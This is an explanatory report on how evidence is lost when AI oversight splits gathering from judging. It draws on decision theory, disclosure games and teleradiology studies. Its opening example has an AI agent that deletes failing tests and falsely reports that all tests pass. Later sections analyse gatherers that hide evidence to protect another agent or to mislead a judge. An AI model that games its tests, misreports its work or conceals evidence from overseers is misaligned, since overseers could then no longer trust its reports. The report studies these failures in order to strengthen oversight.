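# Information loss between evidence gatherers and judges in AI oversight

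## How gathering and judging are divided, and where information can be lost

AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system has done and deciding whether to trust it. Overseers often split that work between one agent that collects the evidence and another that decides what it means. Suppose a company has an AI agent repair some faulty software overnight, and the transcript of its commands, outputs and messages is 500 pages long. A second agent reads the whole transcript and copies out ten excerpts, which a judge model reads to decide whether the first agent did the work honestly. On page 212, the first agent deleted three tests that its repair kept failing, and on page 480 it reported that every test passed. If page 212 is not among the excerpts, the judge will probably call the work honest, which is a reasonable verdict given what it received.

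The *gatherer* (here the second agent) is the person, model or organisation that collects evidence and decides what to pass on. The *judge* is the person or model that reaches the verdict, wholly or mainly from what the gatherer passes on. The *source* is the thing under examination or its complete record (here the 500 pages), and the *packet* is what the judge receives (here the ten excerpts). *Factored oversight* means splitting the evaluation of an AI system into subtasks for different agents, in this case gathering and judging. The arrangement is much older than AI. Radiologists report on scans of patients they never meet, and engineers use an inspector's photographs to judge whether a bridge is safe.

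### Why overseers divide the work

The most obvious reason to separate gathering from judging is cost. A cheap model can read 500 pages and pass ten excerpts to an expensive model or a person. The alternative is a judge that gathers its own evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing family of these judges, which open files, run code or search the web before they decide. They are expensive to run, which is why *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, compares four additional models on only part of its tasks. Dividing the work does not always save money, though, because each extra role requires more model calls.

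Length is another reason. Some current models could take in 500 pages at once, but a person could not read that much in an afternoon, and in practice many judges receive much less than the whole. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on transcripts of AI customer-service agents. The main set-up kept only the beginning and end of any transcript over 12,000 characters, or roughly five pages. Nearly half of the episodes that people later labelled by hand exceeded that limit.

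Expertise is also scarce, and gathering and judging may require different kinds. Judging whether a medical report is sound can require a clinician, but extracting the statements to check does not. One system in the survey by You and colleagues first extracts a report's clinical terms, which the later scoring must cite.

The last reason is independence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes an "examiner" that lists the facts about a piece of software but may not score it, because a model that has settled on a verdict tends to pick out the facts that support it. Nobody has yet tested the design. Overseers sometimes restrict what the judge sees for a similar purpose. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the judge model receives the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and a grading criterion, but not the step-by-step record. The judge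 model is also one of the models being tested, and withholding the record lowers the risk that it favours its own work. The restriction also hides how each agent got its result, which would matter a good deal if the judge were assessing honesty.

The idea of assembling a judgement from parts comes from research on supervising AI systems at tasks too hard for a person to evaluate directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the result until it can help with harder questions. With a hundred-page design document, for example, the person would look only at small parts. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes the wider idea as solving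 problems through small, mostly context-free contributions from agents who do not know the whole problem. Ought (2020) then applied it to evaluation, with judges who each saw one step of an argument about a film review they had not read. The 2018 experiments used toy problems and a hand-written rule for splitting them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that it is still an open question whether splitting helps with questions that people judge badly.

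### Five kinds of loss

Evidence can be lost at five points between the source and the verdict. The names below are working labels for this report, not an established taxonomy, and a single omission can fit two of them.

*Capture loss* occurs when nobody records the evidence. A CT scan may stop a centimetre above the tumour. A drone may film the deck and sides of a bridge but miss the bearings underneath. An agent's transcript logs each command, but You et al. note that the files, databases and screens the agent works on often lie outside the log. If the agent starts a script that later overwrites a results file, the transcript may hold only the command that started the script, so a gatherer could read the whole transcript carefully and still not find the overwrite.

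*Selection loss* occurs when the gatherer does not pass on evidence that somebody recorded. Page 212 in the opening case is an example. A hospital that forwards 40 of its 400 images risks the same loss, as does a bridge inspector who attaches 12 of 300 photographs. This can happen without the gatherer choosing what to omit. Im traced one instance to a formatting rule. A checking model had to approve each change an agent wanted to make to a customer's order, and it worked from a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each recent message. The checker needed to confirm one order's status, but the status began at character 950 and was cut off, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times. In another conversation, the digest shrank to eight messages and dropped the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Both were false alarms, which shows that selection loss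 can make sound work look faulty as well as hide faults.

*Compression loss* is detail or uncertainty that disappears when someone summarises. "Edited the test files" is a true summary of deleting three tests. "Some corrosion on the east beam" may mean surface rust, or a beam that has lost a third of its thickness. Summaries of scans often leave out the uncertainty. A radiologist writes that a mass is probably a cyst but could be a tumour, and the surgeon hears "cyst". An AI judge that gathers its own evidence can also lose detail. You et al. describe judges of long computer sessions that keep the recent steps and replace the older ones with summaries.

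In *context loss*, the judge receives the evidence intact but lacks the background needed to interpret it. Deleting tests looks dishonest if the judge doesn't know that the user asked for it. A shadow on a lung scan looks worrying to a reader who doesn't know about an old operation, and an inspector can't interpret a crack in a bridge pier without knowing whether it appeared last month or has stayed the same width for ten years. In Ought's experiment, judges saw quotations in which a reviewer called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", offered as support for the claim that they were high-school students. The full review made it clear that they were adults, but only through remarks scattered across the text, which no short quotation could convey.

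*Follow-up loss* occurs when a judge cannot ask a question or order a check that it otherwise would have. A radiologist beside the scanner can request another view, and an engineer on the bridge can strike the concrete with a hammer and listen for a hollow sound. The judge of the transcript might want the tests run again, but a model that scores what You and colleagues call a "fixed packet" cannot request this. Follow-up can often repair the other losses. A question can recover an omitted page, the original wording or the user's instructions, and a rerun can sometimes recreate a state that nobody logged. But the judge must first notice that something is missing. In eight of the nine false arguments that Ought's judges accepted, they had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

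Gathering and judging can still be divided when the judge has its own tools. In many of the systems that You and colleagues survey, one component extracts or locates evidence and the next scores it. They use the term "upstream lock-in" for the danger that a flawed extraction constrains every later judgement.

### Misreading and deception

A judge can have the decisive evidence and still get the answer wrong. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes this error from missing evidence, using models that check whether an assistant has shown one customer another customer's data. If the assistant states a plausible street address, no judge could tell from the conversation alone whose address it is. But if it gives the delivery address as "O+", a blood type, the conversation contains the evidence, and a judge that approves the answer has misread it.

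In radiology, misreading may well be more common than information loss, at least among errors that are discovered. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. Causes closer to information loss were much rarer. Failure to consult earlier scans accounted for 5%, and an inaccurate or incomplete patient history for 2%. The errors came from conferences where colleagues reviewed problem cases, so the tally probably undercounts cases in which evidence never reached the images.

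One way to tell gathering faults from judging faults is to give the same judge the full source and see whether its verdict improves. Im did this with 120 episodes. The judge still passed 10 of the 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the company's database, so missing text was not the main problem there. This does not prove that the packet was adequate, because wider access can cause other problems. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), one model scored 77.6% when it judged computer-use tasks directly and 70.4% when it inspected the record through tools, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

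Deception is a fault of the gatherer. An agent that leaves out page 212 to protect the first agent sends the same packet as one that leaves it out for lack of room. Deliberate concealment appears in experiments on *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer before a less informed judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that when people played the adviser, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The remedy depends on whether the gatherer is honest, because telling it exactly what the judge looks for should improve an honest gatherer's packet but would show a dishonest one what to hide. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI agents with no hidden aims could produce safety assessments that look compelling but are badly wrong.

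### Measuring the errors

Suppose overseers have 200 transcripts like the one above, with ten excerpts from each (the counts in this example are invented). To score the judge, they need a *reference standard*, which is what a study treats as the correct answer. Here, it is the verdict of a panel of engineers who read every page and find dishonest work in 40 of the 200 transcripts.

| | Panel finds dishonest work | Panel finds honest work | Total |
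|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Judge passes it | 12 | 152 | 164 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that the judge flags, here 28 of 40, or 70%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 160, or 5%. The two rates should be read together, because a judge that flagged everything would detect every fault but also flag every sound case. Overall agreement with the panel can also mislead, because a judge that passed all 200 transcripts would agree on 160 of them, or 80%, without detecting any faults. Im found that, on real data, always answering "yes" to whether an agent had kept to company policy matched the human labels at least as often as any of the four automatic evaluators in the main comparison.

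Published figures often need translating into these terms. Ought recorded a "false positive" when its judges accepted a false argument, which this report calls a missed fault. Im's "false pass" rate is a share of all episodes, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the detection rate. Reference standards can also be wrong. Im's two annotators agreed about policy compliance only 65% of the time in the first round, although both had read the same policy and full transcripts.

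The *discrepancy rate* is the share of cases in which a second reading differs from the first, so measuring it requires no reference standard. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a discrepancy, which is a disagreement, from an error, which is a reading that is wrong by an appropriate standard. Readers disagree even when they have the same information. Brady cites a test in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans. They differed in a major way from colleagues' earlier reports in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. Disagreement between a remote reader and a reader on the spot therefore points to lost information only so far as it exceeds the disagreement expected between two readings of the same material.

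Low discrepancy can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a second judge reads the same excerpts and differs from the first on six of the 200 transcripts, catching two dishonest ones that the first missed and clearing four honest ones that the first had flagged. The discrepancy rate is 3%, which suggests sound judgement. But both judges passed the same ten dishonest transcripts, a quarter of all the dishonest work, because the gatherer had left out the incriminating page from each. More judges could correct reading mistakes, such as the two that the second judge caught, but finding these ten requires someone to read the full transcripts.

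Burti and colleagues similarly warn that a second reader of a scan may share the first reader's mistaken interpretation. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights and training data to make errors coincide, so AI judges that are copies of one model are more exposed to this problem than people are. Im's judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when asked twice, but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

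## What theory says a judge must lose, and when it loses nothing

A judge that never receives a page of evidence cannot recover it by thinking harder about the other pages. Two theorems make this precise for an ideal judge, which starts from the right probabilities, knows how the gatherer chooses what to pass on, and draws every inference correctly. For such a judge, the gatherer's packet is never more useful than the full source, but it is sometimes as useful.

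### Two theorems about processed evidence

Write θ for the fact in question (say, whether an AI agent's run was bad), X for the source and Y for the packet. Suppose the gatherer makes Y from X alone, perhaps with some randomness, and knows nothing else about θ. Then the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(θ; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Cropping, sorting or summarising the source cannot increase the information it gives about θ. The packet gives as much information about θ as the source only if it keeps everything in the source that bears on θ.

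The condition that the gatherer has no other information matters in practice. A gatherer that reruns the agent's tests does more than process the transcript, so its packet may be more informative than the transcript. The inequality then applies only if X includes the results of the rerun.

Bits are not errors, though, and overseers mostly care about errors. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one body of evidence "more informative" than another if, whatever the decision and its costs, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. He related this to a condition on how the evidence arises. Y is a *garbling* of X if some fixed table of probabilities K satisfies

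P(y | θ) = Σₓ K(y | x) P(x | θ)

K(y | x) is the chance that the gatherer sends packet y after seeing source x, and it must not depend on θ. By Blackwell's theorem, X is more informative than Y exactly when Y is a garbling of X. In the modern form given in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), if Y is a garbling of X, every decision-maker who reasons by Bayes' rule values the source at least as much as the packet, whatever their prior beliefs and loss function.

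One direction has a short proof. A judge that holds the source x can imitate a judge that doesn't by drawing a packet y from the table K and giving the verdict the other judge would give on y. The imitation has the same error rates, so the source cannot be worse. The other direction is harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell proved it for two possible facts, such as bad and good, and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, covered the general case and noted that with two facts the comparison reduces to the two kinds of error, so the source is at least as good if it allows at least as high a detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

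The theorem does not rank every pair of packets. If neither packet is a garbling of the other, which one is better depends on the decision the judge has to make.

### Two clues and one verdict

Suppose 20% of runs are bad and a record can contain two clues, such as a deleted test and a false claim that every test passed. Each clue appears with probability 0.8 in a bad run and 0.2 in a good one, independently of the other. (The numbers here and in the later examples are invented.) The possible records then divide as follows.

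| Clues present | Bad runs, as a share of all runs | Good runs, as a share of all runs | Chance that such a run is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12.8% | 3.2% | 80% |
| Exactly one | 6.4% | 25.6% | 20% |
| Neither | 0.8% | 51.2% | 1.5% |

A judge that minimizes errors flags a run when it is more likely bad than good, which here happens only when both clues are present. It wrongly flags 3.2% of all runs and fails to flag another 7.2% that are bad, for a total error rate of 10.4%. Its detection rate is 64% and its false-alarm rate is 4%.

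Now give the judge less.

| What the judge receives | Best rule | Error | Information about the run, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues | Flag if both are present | 10.4% | 0.316 |
| "Both present": yes or no | Flag on yes | 10.4% | 0.252 |
| "At least one present": yes or no | Never flag | 20% | 0.196 |
| One clue chosen at random | Never flag | 20% | 0.182 |
| Nothing | Never flag | 20% | 0 |

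The randomly chosen clue is present in a bad run 16% of the time and in a good run another 16% of the time, as shares of all runs. A run with the clue is therefore equally likely to be good or bad, and the judge gains nothing by flagging it. That packet doesn't improve this decision, even though it carries more than half of the information in the source. The summary "both present" loses a fifth of the information, but the judge can decide as well with it as with the full source.

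The ranking depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing a bad run is five times as bad as a false alarm. The judge should then flag any run with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad, which includes runs with exactly one clue. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed bad run as 5, the total per 100 runs is 32.8 with both clues, 32.8 with the "at least one" summary, and 39.2 with the "both present" summary. The random clue, at 36, also does better than the "both present" summary, which was perfect before. The loss depends on whether the gatherer's threshold fits the judge's decision, so a gatherer that must summarise needs to know what the judge will do with the answer and how bad each mistake would be.

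The judge must also know which threshold the gatherer used. Suppose the gatherer writes "suspicious signs found" whenever it sees at least one of the two clues, but the judge takes the phrase to mean that it saw both. Of all runs, the judge will then flag 48% and misjudge 29.6%, which is more errors than it would make by ignoring the packet.

### A gatherer with a stake

So far the gatherer has had no stake in the verdict. In the next case it has a stake, sees both clues, and chooses one place in the record to show the judge, who can check directly whether the clue is there.

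If the gatherer wants an acquittal, it will show the judge a place without the clue whenever it can. It will show a place with the clue only when both places have it. A judge that knows the gatherer's aim can therefore flag every run in which it sees a clue, and it errs 10.4% of the time, the same rate as if it had read everything. In this case, the judge does better with a biased gatherer than with random selection.

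A gatherer that wants a flag will show a clue whenever one is present, so the judge learns only that there is at least one, and its error is 20%. If the judge mistook the gatherer's choice for a random draw and flagged whenever it saw a clue, its error would be 29.6%. A judge that thought the two motives equally likely would return to even odds after seeing a clue, and its error would be 20%.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a general version of this game. A salesman has N pieces of data about a product, which he can conceal but not misreport, and the buyer can take in only k of them. Milgrom found an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable items. The buyer assumes that every unreported item is no better than the worst one reported. The two-clue game is the case where N = 2 and k =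 1.

Giving the packet room for both clues would solve the problem of the gatherer that wants a flag. The judge could then treat any clue it has not seen as absent, so the gatherer would have every reason to show both when both are there, and the error would fall to 10.4%.

### When disclosure unravels

Milgrom's better-known result concerns a buyer who can take in everything and detect withholding. In every equilibrium that requires the buyer to act sensibly on each report, the seller discloses everything that matters. A seller with the best possible data shows it. The buyer infers that a silent seller has something less good, so the seller with the next-best data gains by showing that, and so on until only a seller with the worst data has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this *unravelling*. This is encouraging for oversight, because the judge gets honest packets from a self-interested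 gatherer by assuming the worst about gaps. But the result rests on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for AI gatherers.

Unravelling requires that evidence be impossible to forge and that disclosure cost little, although a cost alone need not stop it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models a manager who can pay to reveal what a firm is worth, and full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the value revealed always covers the cost. A gatherer limited to ten excerpts cannot disclose an eleventh, which has the same effect as an infinite cost in this model.

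The judge must also know that the gatherer has the evidence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 work. If the sender may be uninformed, the judge can't tell whether silence means concealment or ignorance. In the two-clue case, suppose the gatherer wants an acquittal, may show both clues or neither, and fails to obtain the record in one run out of five. When both clues are present, it claims to have found nothing. After silence, the run has a 43% chance of being bad, which is too low to justify a flag, so the judge never flags and errs on 20% of runs. With an honest gatherer that failed equally often, the judge would err on 12.3% of runs. Silence stops justifying a flag once genuine failures exceed about 14% of runs. A log of what the gatherer opened would help, because the judge could tell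 a search that found nothing from one whose results were concealed.

Grossman and Milgrom, who each published the unravelling argument in 1981, assumed that every type of sender wants to push the receiver's beliefs in the same direction, as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out. A seller, for example, always wants the product to look better. But an AI gatherer might want to protect one agent and incriminate another, or might have no stable aim, so the judge would not know which direction of bias to suspect.

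Information can be lost when the judge has only a few possible verdicts. Milgrom's buyer can buy slightly more after slightly better news, which gives every seller except the worst a reason to disclose. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers with only a few possible actions, where this incentive may vanish. In the two-clue case, the judge can only flag or pass a run, and it passes unexamined runs because only 20% are bad. A gatherer that wants runs to pass and may stay silent can therefore say nothing about any of them, and the judge will have no reason to flag. If the judge instead announces in advance that it will flag every empty packet, and the gatherer always has the record, the gatherer must show that a clue is absent to avoid a flag. The error then returns to 10.4%, though only the judge's rule for missing evidence has changed.

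Overseers might instead use gatherers with opposite aims. In the one-place game, one gatherer could want an acquittal and the other a flag, with a rule that they show different places. The judge then sees both clues and doesn't need to reason about either gatherer's motives. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for sophistication. They also found that competition is not enough in general if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, and may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is neither. In a later paper, *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, a decision-maker may prefer to consult a single biased expert even when an expert with the opposite bias is available.

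Choosing the evidence well can leave the gatherer worse off. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer picks one policy from a basket and a responder decides whether to accept it. If the responder is bad enough at telling mutually beneficial policies from harmful ones, both prefer that the proposer pick at random. The proposer can also avoid this problem by educating the responder. This suggests using random sampling in oversight when judges are weak and cannot allow for the gatherer's motives. In the two-clue case, however, a random sample only prevents harm and does not help the judge.

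### Reports that the judge cannot check

A judge can verify an excerpt with a page number, but a sentence such as "the agent behaved honestly throughout" is what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that the sender can make up without direct penalty. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), describes the worst case, in which the sender wants the same one of two actions whatever the facts, so nothing it says can inform the receiver. A gatherer that always wants an acquittal leaves the judge at 20% if it describes the clues without showing them, compared with 10.4% when it had to show a real place in the record.

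When the gatherer and judge partly share aims, they can still communicate some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender (here, the gatherer) then divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true value. Wolitzky works through a standard version. Suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the judge wants to set a severity score as close as possible to the truth. The gatherer wants the score to exceed the truth by a bias b. At each boundary, the gatherer must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

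With a bias of 0.05, the scale from 0 to 1 can be divided into at most three intervals: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. The gatherer may know the severity to three decimal places, but the judge can believe only "low", "medium" or "high", and "high" covers more than half the scale. The judge's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 with no report and zero if the judge sees the source. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no report is credible. More space or more detailed wording would not reduce this compression loss, because the gatherer would use the finer scale to exaggerate.

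A judge can sometimes get more from a strategic gatherer by accepting fewer kinds of report. In an example from *Shannon meets Myerson* (2020), a sender observes one of three symbols and a receiver tries to recover it. The receiver is guaranteed to recover only one symbol if it believes every message, but two if it commits in advance to accepting just two of the three messages. A fixed reporting form could work the same way if its designers knew which distinctions the gatherer had reason to blur.

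### Choosing each check in turn

Follow-up loss arises even when the gatherer is honest, because each answer can change which check is worth making next. Suppose corruption enters a record at one of 16 steps, and the only available check is whether the record is sound up to a given step. A judge that chooses its own checks starts with step 8. It then tries step 12 if the record is sound that far, or step 4 if it isn't. Each answer halves the possibilities, so four checks always find the first corrupted step.

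For a 16-step record, a gatherer that has to fix the list in advance needs 15 checks. Only the check at step 5 can distinguish corruption that starts at step 5 from corruption that starts at step 6, and the same is true of every other neighbouring pair, so the list needs all 15. Four fixed checks would divide the record into only five stretches, and the judge could expect to name the right step at most five times in 16. The gap widens with length. For 1,024 steps, a fixed list needs 1,023 checks, while a gatherer that chooses each check after seeing the previous results needs 10.

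A single round of follow-up removes most of the difference. The gatherer first checks steps 4, 8 and 12, which narrows the search to four steps, and the judge then asks for the three checks that separate those four, for a total of six checks instead of 15. The example depends on the form of the check. If the judge could ask any yes-or-no question about the step's number, a fixed list of four would be enough, one for each binary digit. But the gatherer would probably have to find the first corrupted step before it could answer a question such as whether that step is odd-numbered.

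The two-clue example also requires little follow-up. A judge that receives one random clue can stop if that clue is absent, since the other clue could not justify a flag by itself. It needs to ask for the second clue in only 32% of runs, and its error falls from 20% to 10.4%.

### Several gatherers and one judge

Engineers met a related problem in radar and sonar, where scattered sensors each send a short message to a central processor. Tenney and Sandell's 1981 paper founded the field, called *decentralised detection*, and *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews later work. The central processor does worse than it would with all the data, although good processing at the sensors can make the loss small. If the sensors' observations are independent given whether a signal is present, each sensor should calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how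 many times more probable its observation is with a signal than without one. It should then report whether the ratio exceeds a threshold. The thresholds are hard to set because the best one for each sensor depends on the rules the other sensors follow.

Consider two gatherers that each read half of a transcript and rate it low, medium or high for suspicion. In bad runs the three ratings have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and in good runs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Again 20% of runs are bad. A judge that saw both ratings would err 11.2% of the time. But each gatherer may send only "alarm" or "no alarm", and the judge flags a run when both send an alarm, which is its best rule in all three of these arrangements:

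| When the gatherers send an alarm | Judge's error |
|---|---|
| Both on "high" only | 13.6% |
| Both on "medium" or "high" | 16.6% |
| One on "high" only, the other on "medium" or "high" | 12.4% |

The two gatherers are equally able and have equally good evidence, yet they should follow different rules. Neither could find its best threshold from its own half alone. Viswanathan and Varshney describe similar asymmetries in the literature, and say that with many sensors, identical rules usually reduce performance only slightly.

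Finding the best arrangement quickly becomes laborious as sensors are added. Even if the judge considers only rules under which an extra alarm never makes a flag less likely, there are 168 ways to combine the messages of four sensors and 7,581 for five, each with its own best thresholds. Without independence, the problem is generally intractable. Copies of one AI model that read overlapping parts of the same transcript would probably violate that assumption.

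The layout of the sensors also affects performance. With two sensors, having the first report to the second, which then decides, is at least as good as having both report to a separate processor. In long chains, however, the chance of a missed signal falls much more slowly as sensors are added than when they all report directly to the centre. This is a reason for caution about summaries of summaries. Performance improves when the centre sends its tentative verdict back and the sensors adjust their rules.

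### When a judge does better with less

All of these comparisons assume that the judge reads the evidence without effort or error. A real judge may skim, lose track or overweight a vivid detail, so Blackwell's ranking may not hold for that judge. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) studies two kinds of mistake, wrong beliefs about the world and misperception of the evidence, and derives the conditions under which they change or even reverse the ranking of two sources.

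Suppose the judge in the two-clue example receives the whole 500-page record and has a 30% chance of overlooking each clue that is present. Its best rule is still to flag when it notices both, but it now notices both in only 31% of bad runs, and its error rate rises from 10.4% to 15.3%. If a careful gatherer reads the record and sends the judge just one line, "both present" or "not both", the error rate returns to 10.4%. In some experiments with AI gatherers, judges have also done better with filtered evidence than with the full record.

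The theorem still holds, because the judge's real evidence is only what it notices, and the gatherer's line is not a garbling of that. The gatherer helps by noticing clues the judge would miss, so the benefit lasts only while the gatherer reads more carefully than the judge would. If the gatherer also overlooked 30% of the clues, the error would return to 15.3%, and the judge could not notice the mistake without the page.

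## Scans read at a distance: what comparisons from medical practice show

Hospitals have long sent scans to radiologists elsewhere, so these losses have been measured in radiology under working conditions. In *teleradiology*, one hospital takes the scan and a radiologist at another site interprets it, often at night, when a small hospital can't keep a radiologist on duty. The hospital is the gatherer, the remote radiologist is the judge, and the packet is a set of images with a written request. The most closely matched comparison found no loss from remote reading, but the second reading it used as a check could have missed the same things as the first.

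### The same radiologists in two settings

*The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 months of on-call work by 20 radiologists at a university hospital in Greifswald, Germany. At night, at weekends and on public holidays, they read CT scans from the hospital's own scanners and from eight smaller hospitals. All 20 read scans from both sources, and trainees wrote about 70% of the reports for each, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result.

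For a patient in the building, the radiologist could open earlier scans, hospital records and operation reports, and could speak to the patient and the referring doctor. If the patient was at one of the smaller hospitals, the radiologist had the new images and the written request, and could phone the referring doctor or the scanner's technician. Earlier scans were not available, and nobody could question the patient.

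An attending (a senior radiologist) in Greifswald checked each report on the next working day and corrected it where necessary. Two radiologists with more than 20 years' experience then graded every correction without knowing which hospital the scan came from. Adding a missed fracture counted as clinically important, but adding a harmless sinus cyst to a report on a suspected stroke did not.

| | In-house | Remote |
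|---|---|---|
| Reports analysed | 5,509 | 1,700 |
| Any change | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| Clinically important change | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| of which in detecting a finding | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| of which in interpreting a finding | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Storjohann and colleagues had expected the remote reports to need more corrections. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from about 1.6 percentage points in favour of remote reading to about one point against it, so the study could have missed a small loss but probably not a large one. The mix of scans may have slightly favoured the remote reports. Head scans made up 62% of the remote scans and 50% of the in-house ones, and these may need fewer corrections than abdominal scans.

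The final reading is the weaker part of the design, because the attending had no more access to a remote patient's earlier scans than the first reader did. If a small lung nodule looks harmless but was not there a year ago, an in-house attending can open the old scan and correct the report. For a remote patient, both readers call the nodule harmless, and the study counts this as agreement. The rates of change might therefore be equal even if missing scans caused a fair number of errors. Data-protection rules also required the researchers to delete patients' identities, so they could not check the reports against what later happened to the patients.

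Being on site may also help radiologists correct errors before morning, a benefit that the study's exclusions would hide. The study left out any report that somebody edited before the next working day, because the edit overwrote the original. This removed 3.9% of in-house reports and 1.2% of remote ones, and Storjohann and colleagues link the in-house edits to immediate feedback from clinicians. A surgeon might ring to say that the pain is on the other side, for example, and the radiologist would look again. Nobody can tell how many of the overwritten drafts contained mistakes. If all of them had contained important ones, the first drafts would have been wrong in 9.9% of in-house cases and 6.9% of remote ones, so the exclusion doesn't make the remote drafts look better than they were.

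The study gives good evidence that remote radiologists did not overlook more of what was visible in the images. It gives much less evidence about errors that only an earlier scan or a conversation would reveal, though those errors may also be rarer in emergency teleradiology. Storjohann and colleagues cite the radiologist James Thrall's view that emergency teleradiology works well because it covers a limited range of questions and does not need the patient's history or earlier scans. For example, a current scan is usually enough to tell whether a patient is bleeding into the brain.

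### Final readings at the hospital that took the scan

A final reader at the sending hospital can consult the old scans and talk to the ward, so they are more likely to notice what the remote reader lacked. Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads* describes a study by Timothy Platts-Mills and colleagues at a trauma centre in Fresno, California. The centre's own radiologists reread 550 CT scans that a teleradiology group had interpreted overnight, and found major differences in 32 (5.8%). The researchers attributed only eight of the 32 (1.5% of all the scans) to a misinterpretation by the remote reader, and one of those eight led to harm.

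The match with the 5.8% from Greifswald is partly a coincidence, since the two studies graded disagreements differently. Platts-Mills and colleagues had no in-house first readings for comparison, so their figure includes the ordinary disagreement between any two radiologists. The final readers had also seen the overnight report, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Still, if a lot of information had been lost, the better-informed readers should have found more than eight errors in the remote readings.

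Much larger studies report far lower rates. *Interpretations of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training* (Chong, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) analysed 5.9 million examinations from an American teleradiology company. Radiologists at the client hospitals made the final readings and could choose to report disagreements, which the company's own committee then graded. *Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service* (Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) used similar feedback on 126,449 cases. *Radiologist age and diagnostic errors* (Lamoureux, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) left out hospitals that had reported no disagreement all year, presumably because a whole hospital's silence reflects its reporting habits more than the quality of the readings. *Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations*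 (Pfeifer and Dinh, 2021) examined a children's hospital where on-site radiologists routinely rated the overnight reports.

| Study | How a disagreement entered the count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platts-Mills and colleagues | Researchers compared the two readings | 5.8% major |
| Pfeifer and Dinh | On-site radiologists rated reports as routine | 1.6% likely to change care |
| Lamoureux and colleagues | Hospitals gave feedback; silent hospitals left out | 0.5% errors of any size |
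| Agrawal and colleagues | Hospitals gave feedback | 0.18% confirmed errors |
| Chong and colleagues | Hospitals volunteered disagreements | 0.14% major |

The highest rate is about 40 times the lowest. Some of the gap reflects different patients, scans and definitions, but it is hard to believe that the quality of remote reading varies so much. Brady cites a day-to-day error rate of 3–5% for radiologists, and a teleradiology company is unlikely to do 20 or 30 times better. A busy radiologist who corrects a report has little reason to fill in a form about it as well. After adjusting for their estimate of the errors clients left unreported, Agrawal and colleagues claimed only that clinically significant errors stayed below 1%. Voluntary complaints can show which mistakes occur, but a low count is poor evidence that little information is lost when different people gather and judge the evidence.

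Anjali Agrawal, the lead researcher of that study, later set out to show referring doctors that their sparse notes cause mistakes. Her team examined more than 800 cases that hospitals had sent back for quality review. Ridley reported in *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* that poor histories were not associated with more errors or more serious ones. Detailed histories were more common among the cases with errors. The team attributes this to doctors writing more about complicated patients, whose scans are also harder to read. If so, the comparison can't show whether the history helped, because a full history may have prevented some errors in cases that were more likely to go wrong anyway. Experiments in which radiologists read the same scan with and without the history avoid this problem. Agrawal also limited the finding to experienced radiologists reading emergency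 scans.

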